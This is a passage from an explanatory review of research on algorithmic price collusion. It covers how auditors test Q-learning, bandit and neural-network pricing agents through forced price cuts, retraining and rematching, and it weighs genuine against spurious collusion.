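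Neither paper reports both measures for the same policies, so the question remains open. Calvano and colleagues published their code with the article, and Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated it from Fortran into Python and reproduced both the high profits and the price wars. Someone could use this code to settle the question by calculating the one-step loss and the gain from the best plan for each table in a trained set. Until then, the claim that half of the 2020 runs were in Nash equilibrium is uncertain. The audit's figure is easier to interpret because its method is explicit, but the evidence for the original training procedure comes from only five pairs.

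### Retraining one firm against its old partner

An auditor can also search for a better plan by letting a learning algorithm look for one. Courthoud proposes four steps:

1. Choose one of the trained algorithms.
2. Freeze its rival.
3. Reset the chosen algorithm's exploration to its starting level, so that it again prices at random most of the time.
4. Let it learn until its policy stops changing, then compare its profit with what it earned before.

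During the original training, both algorithms stopped exploring at the same time, and near the end each tested little more than single price changes. In retraining, the algorithm can try long sequences of prices against a rival whose policy is fixed. Because only one algorithm is learning and its environment doesn't change, the proof that Q-learning finds the best policy applies again, given enough exploration. A retrained algorithm may still stop short of the best policy, so its gain is a lower bound on what the exact calculation would find.

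Courthoud ran the test in the five-price market described earlier, both on algorithms given only their own last price and on algorithms given both firms' last prices. In both cases the retrained algorithm learned to earn more at its rival's expense. He graphs the gains but does not state an average, so they cannot be compared with the 17.5 percent. Courthoud writes that the new strategies were usually more competitive, "but not always". That would make sense if some of them earn more by getting the rival to raise its prices.

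As a control, Courthoud retrained an algorithm against a firm that always charges the Nash price. The algorithm kept its competitive price. He concludes that retraining can test for collusion because only colluding algorithms change their strategies.

The control shows that the test does not raise a false alarm against that particular rival. But no one can exploit a firm that always charges the Nash price, so the result was certain if the algorithm learned well. There is no control with a rival that does punish. The 15-price version of win-stay lose-shift described earlier is a best response to itself in every state. An algorithm retrained against it would find nothing better, just as if the market were competitive, so the test would find no collusion in a pair that meets the strictest definition of it. Courthoud notes in his slides that a subgame-perfect rival could not be exploited, but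 he does not say that the test would therefore miss this kind of collusion.

If retraining raises the firm's profit, that is evidence against full deterrence, because the firm could have earned more against this rival and the original training didn't find the better strategy. If prices are high and retraining doesn't raise profit, the rival's responses may be keeping the price high, or the algorithm may have failed to find a better strategy.

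### Retraining on a firm's own data

Retraining in the market would be expensive because the algorithm has to try many bad prices, and it would also require every rival to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried to get the same information from one firm's existing records. An algorithm that explores occasionally charges unusual prices, and the records include what followed. For each combination of state and price, he took the most recent profit and the most recent next state, and calculated the best policy based on these values. He then ran this policy against the actual rival.

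Recent records describe the rival's current behaviour better, but there are fewer of them. An estimate based only on the latest observation is current but noisier.

The results were weaker than with full retraining. Algorithms that saw only their own last price switched to more competitive prices and seemed to earn more, though the results were noisy. Algorithms that saw both prices switched more consistently, but their profits did not rise significantly, and Courthoud suspects that the new policy overfitted the records. So in the standard setting, the data-based test detects that the calculated policy differs from the old one, but not that it is better. On his website, Courthoud calls the test "extremely successful", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

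The method would also be harder to apply on the standard grid of 15 prices. With both firms' last prices as the state, the table would have 3,375 entries, compared with 125 for a grid of five prices. For many rarely visited entries, the latest record would date from when the rival was still pricing largely at random, so it would describe a policy the rival no longer follows.

For this test, Courthoud's slides include a different control, a pair of algorithms trained with a discount factor of 0. The calculated policy again stayed competitive. But these algorithms give no weight to future profits and can only search for a better price in the current period, so this control does not show whether a patient firm could exploit the same rival.

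### Scripted rivals

An auditor can also replace the rival with a simple hand-written strategy and see how the trained policy responds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested each of their 2,048 policies against nine such strategies. Their most informative comparison is with a grim-trigger strategy that punishes by charging the Nash price.

Both firms started at the cooperative price and played for 50 periods. From a random pair of prices, the grim-trigger player would usually have treated the policy's last price as a deviation and punished it at once, making the player indistinguishable from a firm that always charges the Nash price. Within four periods, 1,577 of the policies, or 77 percent, had undercut the grim-trigger player. It then punished them permanently, and they never returned to cooperation. In the smaller sample trained to the original stopping rule, four of five policies did the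 same.

The policies' price index averaged 0.155 across all nine opponents, compared with 0.67 against their original partners. It ranged from 0.12 (a price of about 1.53) against a firm fixed at the Nash price to 0.22 (about 1.57) against a firm fixed at the monopoly price. The most profitable one-period replies to these two rivals are much further apart, at about 1.47 and 1.66, so the policies barely adjusted to the rival they faced.

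Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the policies have no working model of the opponent. That is true, but it is equally true of many strategies that punish. A frozen policy with one period of memory cannot identify a grim-trigger player before being punished, and it cannot retain a record of the punishment beyond one period.

The cooperative starting price will also be unfamiliar to most policies. In the 2020 experiment, only 28 percent of runs ended with both firms at the same constant price. The most common such price, 1.78, accounted for a fifth of those runs, or about 5 percent of all runs. Whatever cooperative price the auditor picks, nearly all policies will have settled elsewhere and will respond as they do to any departure from the prices they settled on, usually with a low price. For example, if the 15-price win-stay lose-shift player had settled at 1.78 and met a grim-trigger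 player that cooperates at 1.93, it would immediately drop to 1.47 and set off the permanent punishment.

The test therefore measures whether a policy can cooperate with an unfamiliar opponent on that opponent's terms. A fairer test would start each policy at its own settled prices, against an opponent that cooperates at exactly those prices. That test would show nothing without a forced deviation, because a policy at its settled prices keeps charging them by definition.

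### Rematching frozen policies

Scripted rivals are artificial. Rematching instead pairs policies trained the same way in separate runs, so each faces a new rival of the same kind as the one it trained against.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn were concerned that researchers had tested pricing algorithms only with their training partners, which is like testing a machine learning model on its training data. They used the standard model with 20 prices and eight levels of production cost, from 1.0 to 1.7, and raised product quality along with cost to keep Nash and monopoly profits constant. During training, the average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.87, and a forced price cut produced the usual drop and recovery.

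The researchers then froze the policies and paired each with a policy from another run that had the same cost and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Profits fell to about the Nash level on average and stayed there when play continued until prices settled. When the new rival also had a different cost, the profit gain fell by 72 percent on average. The firm with the lower cost accounted for most of the remaining gain, so the high profit gains in those markets are not a sign that the two firms were cooperating.

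Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment on the standard 15-price grid with 2,000 random matchings, averaging over all 225 starting states. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4 percent of matchings. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's 500 rematched pairs, the profit gain fell to 0.14. These pairs had an average of 2.4 attractors, compared with 1.3 among the original pairs, so their long-run behavior depends more on the starting state.

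Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They compared two runs that had settled on the same high price. In one run every state led back to that price, but in the other some states led elsewhere. When they paired one policy from each run, play could end in several outcomes, none of which was the price both policies had charged before.

A mismatch between settled prices could also cause a collapse, even among policies that punish. Suppose one win-stay lose-shift player has settled at 1.78 and another at 1.82, and both punish by charging 1.47. After a period at 1.47, each returns to its own high price. The resulting pair of prices matches neither player's settled pair, so both punish again and alternate between high and low prices indefinitely. Their average price index is about 0.36, half its value with matching partners.

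Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether different target prices explained the drop by rematching policies whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The index still fell to 0.138. Two win-stay lose-shift players with the same high price and the same punishment would have returned to that high price from every starting state, so the trained policies did not all learn one simple rule with different target prices. They also differ in how they return to the high price, and each policy's route depends on what its original partner would do along the way.

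Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude from these results that nothing survives outside the pair, but the low prices do. Prices picked at random from the standard grid would give an index of about 0.50, far above the 0.134 of the rematched pairs. The contrast is sharper in the 20-price experiment, because at the lowest cost almost every available price is above the Nash price, and firms pricing at random would earn more than the Nash profit. When matched with a new rival, the policies evidently still tend to charge low prices in unfamiliar states, but they no longer return to high ones.

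In the audit's plots, many of the rematched prices were at the very bottom of the grid and the rest were spread over a wide band above it, so an average index of 0.134 does not mean that a typical matching settles near the Nash price.

### Policies that transfer but cannot punish

Eschenbaum and colleagues also looked for policies that would keep prices high against a new rival. Like Courthoud, they trained algorithms that see only their own last price. At the higher cost levels, these algorithms again earned high profits in training and almost the same profits after rematching. They earned less when they continued to learn than when they were left frozen.

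The researchers see this as a way to achieve robust collusion. Firms could agree on the general design of their algorithms, such as which inputs to use, and then train them separately. The researchers argue that competition authorities should watch for coordination at the design stage.

High prices that survive rematching are not evidence of punishment, because a frozen policy that ignores its rival's price can also produce them. From a given starting price, such a policy charges the same sequence of prices against any rival, and Eschenbaum and colleagues found that restarting from random prices hardly changed the outcome. But it cannot respond to a price cut, so a rival can undercut it indefinitely.

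### Rematching with learning switched on

Calvano and colleagues ran the first rematching experiment as part of their 2020 study. They paired algorithms from different runs and turned off random exploration, but let the algorithms keep updating their tables. The average profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again as the algorithms adjusted to each other. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than before the rematch. Turning exploration back on restored the profit gain fully.

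Eschenbaum and colleagues found a similar recovery, even when the firms had different costs. After relearning, each firm's average profit gain was between 0.65 and 0.88, depending on the costs.

Calvano and colleagues take the faster learning as a sign that training offline, before the algorithm enters a market, may be somewhat useful, but Eschenbaum and colleagues think the relearning would still take too long in practice. The recovery in the 2020 experiment took tens of thousands of periods. At one price change per minute, 40,000 periods would take four weeks, and at one per day they would take more than a century.

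For an auditor, the comparison shows how much the result depends on whether learning is left on. A rematching test with frozen policies measures how a policy behaves in a new market before it relearns, so it can make a policy look harmless even if that policy would return to high prices after relearning. With learning on, the test also measures the learning process. The recovery in profits doesn't show whether punishment returned too. To find out, the auditor would have to freeze the new pairs and force a price cut again.

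### Does punishment have to work on strangers?

Calvano and colleagues accept that coordination is "almost completely pair-specific" but still describe the response to a price cut as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard the failure to transfer as evidence against that description. In their view, deterrence is a property of a single agent, so an agent should keep its rule for detecting and punishing deviations when its rival changes. They compare rematching to laboratory experiments in which people play with either a fixed partner or strangers. Changing partners distinguishes a personal norm, which survives the change, from a convention between two people.

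Game theory does not imply that a punishment strategy must work against new rivals. Whether a response deters a price cut depends on what the other firm would otherwise do, so an equilibrium is a property of a pair of strategies. Eschenbaum and colleagues point out that many different strategies can support high prices in a repeated game, and nothing ensures that one firm's half of an equilibrium fits another firm's half. For example, the two win-stay lose-shift players with different high prices punish effectively in their original pairs but not when paired with each other. A policy can also transfer perfectly without punishing anyone if it ignores the rival's price.

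Rematching is still useful because it rules out the stronger claim that each algorithm has learned a general method of deterring rivals from undercutting the high price. That claim would matter to a firm that buys a pricing policy trained elsewhere. It matters less for two firms whose algorithms have adapted to each other over a long period, since their customers pay the high price whether or not the algorithms could sustain it with other rivals.

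The calculation within the original pair is the better evidence on deterrence. In that pair, a single price cut followed by a return to the old policy is almost never profitable, but the best plan usually is. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this incomplete deterrence, which is a fair description if a larger sample trained by the original procedure also shows a gain of 10 percent or more.

Courthoud's retrained algorithms found profitable strategies by trial and error against a rival with a fixed policy, without seeing the rival's table. This weakens the objection that the standard is too strict because no human cartel would pass a test against every conceivable plan, and because a firm might not find the best plan without reading the rival's whole table, as the auditor does. Calvano and colleagues distinguished collusion from failed learning by arguing that an owner would soon replace an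 algorithm that missed large profits. By the same argument, an owner who could raise profits by a tenth through retraining has a reason to do so, provided that the rival's policy stays fixed long enough for the retraining to be profitable.

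## High prices with no punishment behind them

Sometimes the rival's frozen policy does not respond when an auditor forces one firm to cut its price. Prices are then usually high because the algorithms never learned that a cut would raise profit, as in the variants of the standard model where most cuts were profitable.

High prices with no punishment behind them may be common outside the standard model, because many pricing algorithms ignore rivals' prices and so cannot punish deviations. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that considered competitors' prices. It is less obvious why an algorithm that only looks for its most profitable price would miss an easy gain from cutting its price.

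### How two learners return to high prices together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute the problem to a link between the two algorithms' errors, which they call spontaneous coupling. One of their examples has two firms with no production costs, each charging either 2 or 0.50. The number of units customers buy is 3 minus the lower price. They buy all of them from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If only one firm charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. The low price is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does.

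Each firm uses Q-learning without memory, so its table has just two entries, one for each price. Suppose the firms ignore future profit and the learning rate is 0.1. In each period, the entry for the price a firm charged moves a tenth of the way towards the profit it earned, and the other entry stays the same. Both firms have been charging 2, but firm 1 has tried the low price at random a few times, and its entry for that price has just overtaken the other. This is what happens next if neither firm explores:

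| Period | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's entries afterwards (high, low) | Firm 2's entries afterwards (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00, 1.03 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00, 1.05 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00, 1.01 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00, 0.97 | 0.90, 0.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00, 0.97 | 0.91, 0.89 |

In period 1, firm 2 earns nothing at the high price, so it switches to the low one. Both firms now earn 0.625, which lowers their entries for the low price. Their entries for the high price don't change, because neither firm is charging it, and they still mostly reflect the time when both firms charged 2. After two periods, both firms' entries are higher for the high price than for the low one, so they return to it. Firm 1 has never learned that charging 2 against a rival at 0.50 earns nothing. Firm 2 learned this in period 1, but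 its entry fell only to 0.90, which is not low enough to keep it from going back.

The path in the table isn't a punishment, because these algorithms have no memory of past prices and give no weight to the future. It looks just like one, though, since one firm cuts its price, the rival follows, and both prices recover. If the auditor left learning on during the test, a forced cut by firm 1 in period 1 would produce exactly this path. Freezing the learned tables before the test lets the auditor tell the difference, because a frozen policy without memory charges 2 whatever its rival does.

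Random exploration can break the cycle by correcting the outdated entry, but it may take a great deal of it. Banchio and Mantegazza work this out for a game in which two players each hold two dollars and can pay them into a pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Each player always does better by keeping the money. In a continuous-time approximation with identical starting estimates, cooperation can persist only if the exploration probability is below

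1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8, the threshold for the exploration probability is about two thirds, while researchers usually set that probability at a tenth or less. At a tenth, the formulas imply that both players prefer to cooperate about 99 percent of the time. But even below the threshold, some starting estimates lead to lasting defection.

Banchio and Mantegazza consider spontaneous coupling a form of collusion because an outsider could not tell its outcome from that of a punishment scheme among firms that monitor each other imperfectly. It isn't collusion under Harrington's definition, and an auditor with the frozen policies can distinguish it from a punishment scheme.

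### Updating one price or all of them

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared algorithms that update only the entry for the price they charged with algorithms that update the entries for all prices. The second kind calculates what each other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the example above, firm 1 would calculate in period 2 that charging 2 would have earned nothing, and its entry for the high price would fall to 0.90. In period 3 that entry would fall to 0.81, below the low price's 0.97, so the firm would have no reason to return to the high price.

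The simulated market had 100 possible prices up to 10 and a production cost of 2, and the cheaper firm served all customers. According to Calvano and colleagues, the algorithms that updated one price at a time settled on prices well above cost, while the others quickly learned the competitive price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that if one action is always the most profitable, an algorithm that updates all its entries at the same speed will learn it. This holds even if its rivals use different algorithms, as long as they keep trying all their actions occasionally.

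To update its estimate for every price, the algorithm needs information on how customers would have responded to prices it didn't charge. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, add that Asker and his co-authors programmed these algorithms to assume that rivals behave competitively. Collusion still emerged where the algorithms could condition on past prices and gave weight to future profit. Full updating therefore removes one source of high prices but doesn't prevent punishment strategies.

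Spontaneous coupling also requires the two firms to change their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues varied how often this happened, using algorithms without memory and a grid of 20 prices. When the firms never moved together, profits were close to the competitive level. In a two-price version, they let the algorithms cooperate through 100,000 simultaneous updates and then made the firms update at different times. Cooperation collapsed because a firm that returned to the high price now faced a rival still charging the low one. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that this kind of high pricing is unlikely in retail markets, where firms change prices at different times, but bidders in repeated auctions do move simultaneously.

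### Experiments that move together

A bandit algorithm treats each price as a slot machine with an unknown average payout and tries to find the best one. It does not model rivals at all. Hansen and colleagues studied a widely used type called upper confidence bound, or UCB. In its basic form, the algorithm gives each price a score in period t:

score = average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the algorithm has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried prices, so the algorithm explores systematically and chooses at random only to break ties.

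In the main simulations, each firm has no costs and sells 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Two UCB algorithms ran for two million periods, with random noise added to the profits they observed. Prices ended up at the competitive level when the noise was large and at the monopoly level when it was small.

The demand formula shows why. If the rival's price averages 0.40 and is unrelated to the firm's own, the firm's sales are 0.72 − 0.9p on average, and its best price is 0.40. But two identical algorithms that receive nearly identical data will try the same prices at the same times. If the rival's price always equals the firm's own, sales are 0.48 − 0.3p. Raising the price then seems to lose few customers, and the firm's best price appears to be 0.80. Noise gives the two firms different data, so their prices match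 less often. At the lowest noise level, the firms' final prices were within one cent of each other in 69 percent of simulations, compared with 3 percent at the highest.

Hansen and colleagues also ran algorithms that picked a random price 1 percent of the time, and these priced competitively at every noise level. *Misspecified Explore-then-Exploit Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) reports a similar problem in pricing systems that experiment first and then use what they learned.

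Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study when bandit algorithms end up preferring the high price in a two-price game. Their algorithms know only their own prices and profits. The answer depends mainly on how randomly they explore:

- **No randomness.** Two identical algorithms always learn to prefer the high price. Once they make the same choice in every period, neither sees what undercutting earns, so they end up comparing joint high prices with joint low prices.
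- **Randomness that ends or fades.** Either outcome is possible. If both firms experiment at random for a fixed time and then commit to a price, the chance of high prices falls exponentially with the length of the experiment.
- **Constant randomness.** Algorithms that always explore with the same probability never learn to prefer the high price in the long run.

Douglas and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for exploration that fades slowly. High prices are likely if firms earn less than about a quarter as much by pricing low together as by pricing high together, on a scale where an undercut firm earns 0. In the two-price version of the standard model, the ratio is about 0.48, so the rule predicts low prices. This fits the 2020 experiment, where algorithms without memory set nearly competitive prices.

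Two firms' algorithms can both learn to prefer the high price even if they aren't identical. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB algorithms different exploration settings, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated games ended with both preferring the high price. When one firm started up to 99 periods before the other, 38 percent of 71,000 games ended this way.

The result for constant exploration seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose algorithms also explore at a constant rate but keep returning to cooperation. The results probably differ because the bandits weight all past profits equally, so their estimates eventually settle. A Q-learning algorithm with a fixed learning rate keeps replacing old information with new, so the cycle can continue. So an auditor who knows only that an algorithm explores at random can't predict whether it will price high.

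### A seller that never reacts

So far, high prices without punishment have come from algorithms that fail to find a more profitable price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can be high even when neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm. In its model, the two sellers have identical products and no costs, and customers all buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1.

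One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much per period as any single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The other seller draws its price from the same distribution in every period, whatever its rival does.

Suppose the second seller picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.50, so the learner settles at about 0.50 and earns 0.25 on average. The random seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

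The random seller can do much better with a different distribution. On a very fine price grid, it could charge 1 about 37 percent of the time and otherwise draw prices between 0.37 and 1, with probabilities that let the learner earn about 0.37 at any price in that range. A slight adjustment makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The random seller then undercuts the learner 63 percent of the time. On average, each seller earns about 0.37 and customers pay about 0.74, which agrees with Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical results for grids of up to 200 prices.

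They prove that such a pair can be an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms if the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means it also could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. The result challenges the argument that high prices without punishment must come from a mistake that an owner would want to correct.

The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than the learner. But the learner would adapt and lower its own price, so the gain would not last. Ordinary learning deters undercutting here, although neither algorithm contains a rule for punishing it. A test on frozen policies would miss this, because the learner can respond only by learning, which freezing prevents.

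Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts that the outcome is not competitive but denies that it is collusion. He argues that collusion takes at least two participants and that only the other seller behaves non-competitively, since the learner does what any good pricing algorithm would do when demand appears stable. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that an audit of each seller's regret would catch the non-competitive seller. That seller may have no plan to manipulate anyone, however. Aaron Roth, a co-author of the original result, told Quanta Magazine that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025).

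Hartline's objection is a persuasive argument against the word "collusion", because the learner has no better way to compete. But customers still pay far more than the competitive price.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if the algorithms keep prices high because a cut would provoke retaliation, and spurious if the algorithms have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. They developed the distinction in reply to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose results raised the possibility that the high prices in the 2020 experiment were spurious too.

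Their evidence comes from comparing random exploration with optimistic initialisation, the method Asker and his co-authors used. With this method, every value estimate starts far too high and falls as the algorithm tries each price.

Calvano and colleagues tested algorithms that explored at random and optimistic algorithms in a market with identical products, a cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices. Without memory, the algorithms that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic ones settled much higher. With memory, only the optimistic algorithms set high prices when future profit hardly mattered, as in the 2021 version of the study.

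They also forced price cuts. The algorithms that explored at random and gave enough weight to the future responded with punishments. The optimistic algorithms did not, whether they had no memory or had memory and a discount factor close to 0. This test is informative only for the algorithms with memory, because those without it can't observe a cut and so couldn't have responded.

Spurious collusion can have causes other than the optimistic initialisation that Calvano and colleagues suggest. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, algorithms that explore at random can also end up at high prices if their exploration fades, and UCB algorithms can do so without optimistic starting values. In these cases, each algorithm learns too little about what it would earn by pricing differently from its rival.

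Abada and Lambin argue that insufficient exploration explains seemingly collusive prices in general. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report that in Abada and Lambin's experiments, algorithms with too little memory to make threats reached high prices only when their exploration was limited. Conjeaud and colleagues cite later work by Abada and co-authors in which more advanced algorithms outperformed Q-learning without colluding. If the criticism is right, even the cases that look like genuine collusion are failures to learn, and their apparent punishments do not explain the high prices.

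For algorithms without memory, the criticism fits the evidence well. Calvano and colleagues themselves found that mixing more random exploration into optimistic initialisation brought prices closer to cost. For algorithms with memory, the evidence is mixed. In the two-price experiment by den Boer and colleagues, slower-fading exploration produced many more punishing equilibria, the opposite of what we would expect if too little exploration were the whole explanation. But in the 2026 audit, an average firm could gain 17.5 percent from the best plan, so algorithms with memory also miss large profits. Too little exploration probably explains why policies fail to exploit weaknesses in their rivals' responses, but not why those responses exist.

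Both mechanisms can occur in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a financial market in which Q-learning algorithms trade on private information about an asset's value. The traders earn more if all of them trade cautiously, because heavy trading moves the price and reveals what they know. When other investors' random trades caused little noise, the algorithms learned to trade aggressively after price movements that suggested one of them had stopped trading cautiously. When there was a lot of noise, they stayed cautious because a few unlucky losses had led them to abandon aggressive trading. They rarely tried it again, so they didn't correct the mistake. A forced deviation distinguishes the two cases. In the first, the other traders respond aggressively and later return to cautious trading, while in the second they don't retaliate in this way.

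### What an auditor can conclude from no response

If the rival does not respond to a range of forced cuts, and the cuts are profitable, the auditor can rule out punishment by the frozen policies as the reason for the high prices. The auditor can then look for other causes by checking whether the algorithm observes rivals' prices, how it explores, and whether it updates its estimates for every price or only for the one it charged. Repeating the test with learning switched on would show whether the rival eventually follows a lasting cut.

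The right remedy depends on why prices are high. Prohibiting algorithms from using rivals' prices would not affect the bandits, which never used that information. More random exploration would lower prices in the simulations of Hansen and colleagues, but could make punishment more common among algorithms with memory.

None of these tests measures the harm to customers. In the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, customers could pay 0.80 instead of 0.40 without any threat between the firms. An auditor has to estimate the competitive price and compare it with what the firms charge to measure that harm.

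## Probing neural networks and language models

Q-tables and bandits are easy to audit because they store little information. Recent studies replace them with neural networks. A neural network is a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as last period's prices, into an output, such as the next price. An auditor can still freeze a network and force a price cut, but several arguments from the earlier audits rely on the policy being stored in a table.

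### What changes without a table

Like the Q-tables in the standard model, the simplest pricing networks take two inputs, the firm's own last price and its rival's. These prices can take any value within a range, so the auditor can't list the network's response to every possible pair. But the auditor can feed the network a fine grid of price pairs and record the price it sets for each. Holding the firm's own last price fixed and varying the rival's gives a response curve, the counterpart of a Q-table's reaction function. With only two inputs, this method misses very little.

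Many networks also give each possible price a probability, and the firm draws its price at random from these probabilities. The auditor can replace the draw with the average price, or run the market many times from the same saved state, with and without the forced price cut, and compare the results.

Two arguments about Q-tables don't carry over to neural networks. First, play between two Q-tables must eventually repeat, which helps explain why prices recover after a disturbance, but play need not repeat when prices are continuous. Second, the auditor can't explain a network's low price in a rarely visited state as a starting value that learning never corrected. A network has no separate entry for each state, so what it learns in one state also changes its prices in similar ones.

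Calvano and colleagues' argument from overshooting is stronger for neural networks than for Q-tables. A network usually gives similar prices in similar states, so a sharp drop after a small cut is more likely to be something it learned.

### A network that learns in 50,000 periods

Q-learning needs roughly a million periods to settle in the standard model. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used average-reward soft actor-critic to cut this to about 50,000 periods, which is a little under six years if prices change every hour.

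Each firm has two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor takes last period's two prices and produces the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the firm draws its next price. The critic estimates how profitable a given price will be in a given state, including later profits. In every period, the algorithm picks 128 past experiences at random from its memory, adjusts the critic to fit the profits in them, and shifts the actor towards prices that the critic estimates to be more profitable. "Soft" means that the actor must keep its prices somewhat random, though less so where one price is clearly best. "Average-reward" means that the algorithm maximises average profit per period, without discounting future profits. Discounting makes little sense when periods are short, because with a factor of 0.99 per half hour, a profit a year away would be worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit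 today.

Frick trained 100 pairs. Their profit gains ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.30, well below the 0.85 in the 2020 experiment. Frick puts the profit gain of two firms pricing at random at 0.40, which is also above this average.

To test for punishment, Frick froze the actors, replaced each random draw with its mean, and let prices settle for 50 periods. Frick then forced the usual cut to the best one-period price on each firm in each pair, at five points in training. The gains in the table are the average percentage change in the deviator's profit over 100 periods.

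| Periods of training | Cuts that did not pay | Median gain | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 0.0012% | 0.0083% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 0.0042% | 0.035% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 0.0071% | 0.044% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 0.0059% | 0.033% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 0.0029% | 0.017% |

Frick reports in the abstract that learned punishments make price cuts unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. According to the main text, this is the share of tested deviations, with two tested per pair. High prices are mutual best responses only if neither firm can gain by cutting its price, so at most 36 percent of pairs qualify, and fewer if punishment deters only one firm in some pairs.

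The share was also no lower after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price. A firm near the Nash price is already charging almost its best one-period price, so it gains little from a cut, and a slight response from the rival can turn that gain into a loss. An unprofitable cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment unless prices are high.

### Why the gains are so small

Frick stresses that where cuts do pay, the gain is typically a few hundredths of a percent. Gains this small do not by themselves show near-perfect deterrence, because they would be small even without punishment. At a profit gain of 0.30, both firms charge about 1.56. The logit formula puts the best one-period cut at a price of about 1.51, which raises profit by about 1 percent in that period. Spread over 100 periods, this comes to 0.01 percent, even if the rival never responds. If the rival never responded,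 the firm could repeat the cut and earn the 1 percent in every period.

Many of the losses are tiny too. After 50,000 periods, the 25th percentile of the gains is −0.0017 percent, which adds up to 0.17 percent of one period's profit over 100 periods, so nearly a third of the unprofitable cuts lost less than that. In the 2020 experiment, the average cut from 1.78 cost the deviator 60 to 80 percent of one period's profit.

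Longer price cuts give a somewhat stricter test. Of the cuts that were unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83 percent were still unprofitable when the firm kept the same low price for five. Those cuts make up about 30 percent of all tested deviations. Frick also tried other one-period prices, and on average none did better than the standard cut. None of these checks finds the best complete plan, which earned Q-learning firms 17.5 percent in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. An auditor could use a fine price grid to approximate the best plan for Frick's networks, since each network has only two inputs.

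### The response in individual runs

In runs where the price cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for one period and then both prices climbed back gradually. Frick plotted the distribution of price changes in each period as well as the average, and found the same drop and return in all of these runs, with much less variation than among Q-learning agents. Prices recover because, when both firms have charged the same low price, both policies set a slightly higher one, and this repeats until prices return to their original level.

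Frick chose these runs because the price cut had failed, so the rivals' response is unsurprising. About 20 percent of the simulations with profitable cuts showed the same pattern in a weaker form, which is more informative. Those networks had learned to respond, but too weakly to deter a cut, and more training did not strengthen the response.

A sweep over all price pairs showed that the pair of policies Frick plots in full has two resting points, one at a high price and one close to the Nash price. Prices return to the high point after a small cut, but after a large one they settle near the Nash price permanently as punishment. The standard cut would miss this pattern, which no run in the 2020 experiment showed. Other pairs of policies have one or two resting points, so an auditor who tries only one size of cut could badly misjudge how long the punishment lasts.

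With three firms, price cuts were unprofitable in 30 percent of cases, and the profit gain was about 0.25. With four firms, punishments took about 100,000 periods to appear.

### Networks with high prices and no response

In a footnote, Frick reports that a different training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), produced much higher profits without punishment. PPO, which learns only from recent experience, reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, and its policies charged high prices whatever the rival did. An auditor who looked only at profits would wrongly conclude that PPO was the more likely of the two methods to have learned a reward-punishment strategy.

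In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025) found almost no punishment in a third kind of network, the deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-table with a network that estimates its entries. Costs rose from time to time, following real inflation data, and each firm chose a markup over cost from 15 options. Late in training, the researchers forced one firm to charge the Nash price and checked whether its rival cut its price within five periods. The rival did so in 2 of 50 runs. Profits were still above the Nash level, with an average profit gain of 0.27 without inflation and 0.32 with it.

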